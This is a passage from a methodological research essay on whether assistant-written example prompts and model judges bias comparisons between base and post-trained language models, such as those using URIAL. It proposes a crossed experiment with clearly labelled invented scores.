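Those models often repeat a question or follow it with others instead of answering it. Lake and colleagues found a subtler difference on their controversial questions, which all allow a yes or a no. They took five answers to each question from each model and had GPT-4 classify them. The Llama 2 base model mostly chose one side, and its five answers often disagreed. Llama 2 Chat mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently. The average word overlap between a model's answers to the same question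 was 0.17 for the base model, 0.23 with URIAL and 0.36 for the chat model. The base model could evidently argue either side, so it probably had the material for a balanced answer. The chat model seems to have acquired the habit of giving one nearly every time in post-training.

A weaker version of the default claim holds for some models. With URIAL's decoding settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 answered ordinary questions fairly well without examples, and the three base models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused about half of harmful requests. But both results changed with details such as the temperature or the markers around the question. A base model has no single default, because every prompt suggests some kind of document. A more informative measure would be how often a model behaves like an assistant across a range of plain prompts.

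### The share claim

The objection about authorship is the most serious one here, because an assistant's answers can inflate the share of the gap closed. That share can't measure what pretraining contributed, because it depends on how hard someone worked on the prompt. Extending the argument about ability to credit pretraining with everything a prompt evokes doesn't solve this. If researchers improved a prompt until the base model matched the tuned model exactly, pretraining's share would rise to 100%, although neither model had changed.

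Another, more basic difficulty is that a tuned assistant needs both stages, so their contributions don't have to add up to 100%. Post-training alone, on so little text, would hardly produce a model that could write a sentence, so pretraining accounts for nearly everything if we measure a stage's contribution by what is lost without it. But post-training may be the stage that made refusals reliable.

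The evidence still supports a narrower but useful conclusion, that a given prompt closes a given share of the gap between base and tuned models on a given test. Lin and colleagues recommend URIAL for finding out what a base model has already learned and what post-training still has to add, and it works well for factual knowledge. For manner and refusals, researchers first have to find out how much the prompt itself added.

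### Doesn't every example specify the behaviour?

One could object that this standard is unfair to assistants, because any example answer specifies how the base model should continue. A patient answer by a retired chemistry teacher specifies patience just as much as a patient answer by ChatGPT does, so replacing the assistant with the teacher would only swap one specification for another.

It's true that an assistant-free prompt doesn't reveal how a base model behaves when nobody specifies anything, but the two prompts specify different things. A researcher who asks ChatGPT for a clear answer about onions also gets choices that result from post-training, about how much to warn, when to offer further help, and which requests to decline. Han wanted a consistent style and got ChatGPT's refusals too.

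The chemistry teacher also has unnoticed habits, but they come from the kind of life and reading that produced most of the pretraining text, so they don't reintroduce the effects of post-training into the comparison. They may still make the base model perform better or worse, which is a reason to use many writers rather than one.

The objection also suggests the right measurement, which is the difference between the two prompts' results. If both prompts ask for a clear, relevant, complete answer, the effect of that request should largely cancel, leaving mainly the effect of the writer.

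### A model judge can favour the style in the examples

Post-training can also affect the comparison through the scoring, even if the examples don't change the quality of the base model's answers. In most of the studies, a tuned assistant, usually a version of GPT-4, scored the answers. If it gives higher scores to answers that resemble an assistant's, examples in that style will raise the base model's score without making its answers more useful.

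This problem could affect URIAL's scores, because the base model and its judge received much the same description of a good answer. Under URIAL's rules, answers should be well-structured and detailed, with an engaging tone. Lin and colleagues instructed GPT-4, as the judge, to reward a "well-structured" answer under clarity, detail under depth, and an engaging, natural tone under engagement.

Lake and colleagues, who used the same instructions, considered the known biases of model judges. They argued that biases such as a reluctance to use the whole scale don't matter when one compares similar systems under a fixed procedure. That works for a bias that affects every answer equally. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write a judge's score for a response r as roughly its true quality plus a bias:

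S(r) ≈ Q(r) + b(r)

For one response written after assistant-written examples and another written after assistant-free ones, the difference in scores is then

S(assistant) − S(free) ≈ [Q(assistant) − Q(free)] + [b(assistant) − b(free)]

The last bracket is zero if the bias is the same for both, but not if the judge favors the assistant's style. In that case, using a fixed procedure does not remove the error.

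Recent evidence shows that judges do have such preferences, though they vary a lot. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a test. For criteria that an answer had failed, it compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On code, GPT-5's rate was 20 times higher for its own answers. But 97% of its verdicts were right overall, so this ratio compares small error rates, and a model that made a mistake in its code may simply miss the same mistake when judging. On instruction following, eleven of the twelve judges favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

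Pombal and colleagues' results on medical conversations are more relevant to helpfulness scores. Self-preference shifted scores in those conversations by up to 10 points, and it affected scores on communication more than scores on accuracy. In their instruction-following tests, self-preference was also much worse when a judge chose between two answers than when it rated one at a time. Han's win rates and AlpacaEval 2.0 both compare pairs of answers.

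*UDA* (2025) reports that self-preference on one benchmark ranged from −38% to +90% depending on the judge, so some models underrate their own work. No single correction for self-preference would therefore work for every judge.

In the URIAL studies, though, the judge scored a base model's imitation of an assistant, not the judge's own answers. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that style alone matters. They measured a judge's bias as the win rate it gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other models gave them. For the Llama-3.1-8B base model, prompted to act as a judge, the bias was 18.7 percentage points, and it fell to 7.2 after another model rewrote both sides' answers in the same style. For the 70-billion-parameter version, it fell from 3.3 to 1.4. More than half of the bias therefore disappeared when the styles matched, but the larger model had little bias to begin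 with, and GPT-4 is a more capable judge than either.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closer to the situation in a prompted control. They fine-tuned one copy of the Mistral-7B base model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5. When GPT-4o compared the two on AlpacaEval 2.0, it preferred the model trained on its own answers 55.1% of the time, while Gemini preferred that model only 36.8% of the time. The effect almost vanished when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Li and colleagues also found that rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the bias between the GPT and Gemini judges, from 17.5% to 9.0% on their measure.

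They also tried putting four of each assistant's answers in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The bias disappeared, measuring −2.7% compared with 23.6% after fine-tuning. This is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against the worry about judges. But both prompts contained an assistant's answers, so a judge biased toward assistants in general, but not toward GPT-4o in particular, would show no bias in this test and could still mark down the chemistry teacher. The model that read the examples may also have had some fine-tuning on human-written answers, which could have made it less likely to imitate the examples.

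### What URIAL's human checks cover

Lin and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements against people's. Annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's explanations for its scores, and human choices between pairs of answers agreed with GPT-4's 87.8% of the time.

People also compared URIAL with tuned models directly, on 100 requests. They preferred Mistral-7B with URIAL in 20.0% of comparisons and Mistral's tuned version in 8.9%, and called the other 71.1% a tie. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 16.5%, 8.4% and 75.1%. URIAL's good results therefore don't come only from using GPT-4 as the judge.

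The agreement figure is weaker evidence for GPT-4's reliability as a judge than it appears. If it covers these same comparisons, a judge that always declared a tie would agree with people on more than 70% of them. People also chose only between two answers in an assistant's style, one from a tuned model and one from a base model imitating an assistant, so the figure can't show whether GPT-4 overrates that style compared with a plain answer.

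People may also like an assistant's style, in which case the higher score reflects a real preference and the style is part of what makes an assistant useful. Human judges are needed to tell whether people like the style or only GPT-4 gives it higher scores.

### A crossed experiment

A better test would compare example answers from four kinds of author: a tuned assistant, a person imitating one, a person with no assistant to imitate, and the base model itself. It would try each kind with base models trained on text from before and after ChatGPT, and with both human and model judges, for a total of 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions. It would also need to score each base model with no examples and compare it with its own tuned version.

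All the authors would answer the same questions, preferably ones that people posted before ChatGPT. The prompts would mark questions and answers plainly but contain no rules, since URIAL's rules come from Llama-2-chat. The answers would need to be about the same length and equally correct. Half the prompts would include a harmful request, which every author would refuse outright in the first sentence, and the other half would not. Otherwise a difference in refusals could again reflect one missing sentence, as it partly did when GPT-4 answered URIAL's questions.

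Assistants tend to write long answers, so matching the answers with a limit of 120 words removes one of the habits the experiment is meant to detect. The experiment would be worth repeating with answers of natural length, to see how much that habit adds.

Each kind of author also needs many sets of answers. Suppose that the share of the gap closed varies between prompts by the same kind of author with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points (an invented figure). The standard error of the difference between two kinds, with n prompts each, is

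8 × √(2 ÷ n)

With one prompt each, as in most published comparisons, that is 11 points, which is enough to hide a substantial effect. Using 20 prompts each reduces it to 2.5 points.

The main result would be the leak, which we can define as the share of the gap closed with assistant-written answers minus the share closed with assistant-free ones:

leak = share(assistant) − share(free) = [S(assistant) − S(free)] ÷ [S(tuned) − S(none)]

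S(none) is the base model's score without examples, and S(tuned) is the tuned model's score. The table shows an example for one old base model. All the scores are invented, and both judges rate the same responses from 1 to 5.

| Example answers by | Human judges | Share of gap closed | Model judge | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no examples) | 2.00 | 0% | 2.00 | 0% |
| The base model itself | 3.25 | 50% | 3.12 | 40% |
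| An assistant-free person | 3.50 | 60% | 3.40 | 50% |
| A person imitating an assistant | 3.70 | 68% | 4.07 | 74% |
| A tuned assistant | 3.75 | 70% | 4.10 | 75% |
| Nobody, but tuned | 4.50 | 100% | 4.80 | 100% |

With human judges, the leak is 70 − 60 = 10 percentage points. A study that used only the assistant's answers would report that prompting closes 70% of the gap, but a prompt without an assistant's influence closes 60%. With the model judge, the leak is 75 − 50 = 25 points. Both judges rated the same responses, so the additional 15 points come from the change of judge.

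In this invented case, the imitator's answers do almost as well as the assistant's, which suggests that the habits people notice account for most of the leak. The base model's own answers do worse than the person's, so part of the person's contribution is ordinary good writing.

### How to read the results

The leak may differ between behaviours, so the researchers should calculate it separately for factual accuracy, helpfulness and refusals. They should also test kinds of requests that the examples don't cover, since unnoticed choices are most likely to show up there.

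| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| No leak in any condition | Authorship doesn't matter for this behaviour, and the published shares need no correction for it |
| A leak with both kinds of judge, in old base models | The examples import results of post-training that people also value |
| A leak with the model judge only | The base model's answers are no better, but the judge likes their style |
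| A leak in old base models but not in new ones | New base models have already learned the assistant's manner from their training text |
| A larger leak in new base models than in old ones | Assistant-written examples lead the model to imitate assistant answers from its training text |
| A negative leak | The assistant's answers are worse examples than a person's, whatever they import |

Finding no leak in a new base model could mean that authorship never mattered, or that the training text had already had the effect the examples would otherwise have. Only tests on the old base models can distinguish these explanations.

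The difference between old and new models could go either way. A new base model that acts like an assistant without much prompting has less to gain from an assistant's examples. But in the earlier example with invented odds, adding assistant transcripts to the training text raised the chance of a refusal far more after assistant-styled answers than after plain ones, so for refusals the leak could well be larger in newer models.

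Judges' scores might also miss traits that a base model picks up from the examples. Li and colleagues found that the judges they tested could not reliably recognise the work of their own students, while a small classifier trained to tell three assistants' students apart did so with 82.4% accuracy. A similar classifier could be trained to identify who wrote the examples in a base model's prompt from the model's responses. If it succeeded on new topics, that would show that the examples had passed on traits of their author, even if the scores did not reflect them.

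### What makes the experiment hard

Few capable base models were trained only on text that predates ChatGPT. Llama 2 is probably the most practical choice, but it is much weaker than current models, so a difference between it and a new model could come from ability rather than training text. The gap in helpfulness between Llama 2 and its chat version is also small, which makes any result expressed as a share of that gap unstable.

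A cleaner experiment could train two new models with the same design and the same amount of text, but with assistants' answers removed from one model's training data. *Alignment Pretraining* did something similar with text about AI, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. The experiment is affordable at that size, though the result might not hold for larger models. Removing every trace of assistants from recent web pages would be difficult, so it might be easier to use only pages from before November 2022.

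Human authorship is hard to prove. The date on an old forum post can show that it predates chatbots, but the researchers can't ask its writer to shorten it or answer another question. New writers can follow instructions, and supervising them while they write offline would prevent them from using a chatbot, but it wouldn't remove the influence of chatbot answers they have read over the past few years. Using both sources would help because they have different weaknesses.

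Human judges would have to work without a model's help, and the experimenters should hide who wrote the examples from both human and model judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming an answer's author can bias model judges in either direction. Hiding the labels doesn't fully solve the problem, since *UDA* describes large models as favouring their own answers even when the answers are anonymous. Several model judges from different companies would be better than one, although in tests by Pombal and colleagues a panel of five reduced the bias without removing it.

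### What to report about a prompt

Much of the uncertainty about the published studies could have been avoided with a few more sentences in each paper. Anyone who uses a prompted base model as a control should print the whole prompt, with its version, and report:

- who wrote the questions, the answers and the rules, when they wrote them, and whether a model drafted or edited any of the text
- who or what selected the examples, from how many candidates, and by what measure
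- whether any example contains a refusal, and how long the answers are
- the base model's score with no examples, using the same format and decoding settings
- the date of the newest text the base model was trained on, and any instruction data or model-written text known to be in it
- which model judged the answers, and whether it is related to the model that wrote the examples

If the authors can run only one extra experiment, they should have a few people answer the same questions without a chatbot and repeat the comparison. Three short answers would take each person perhaps half an hour to write.
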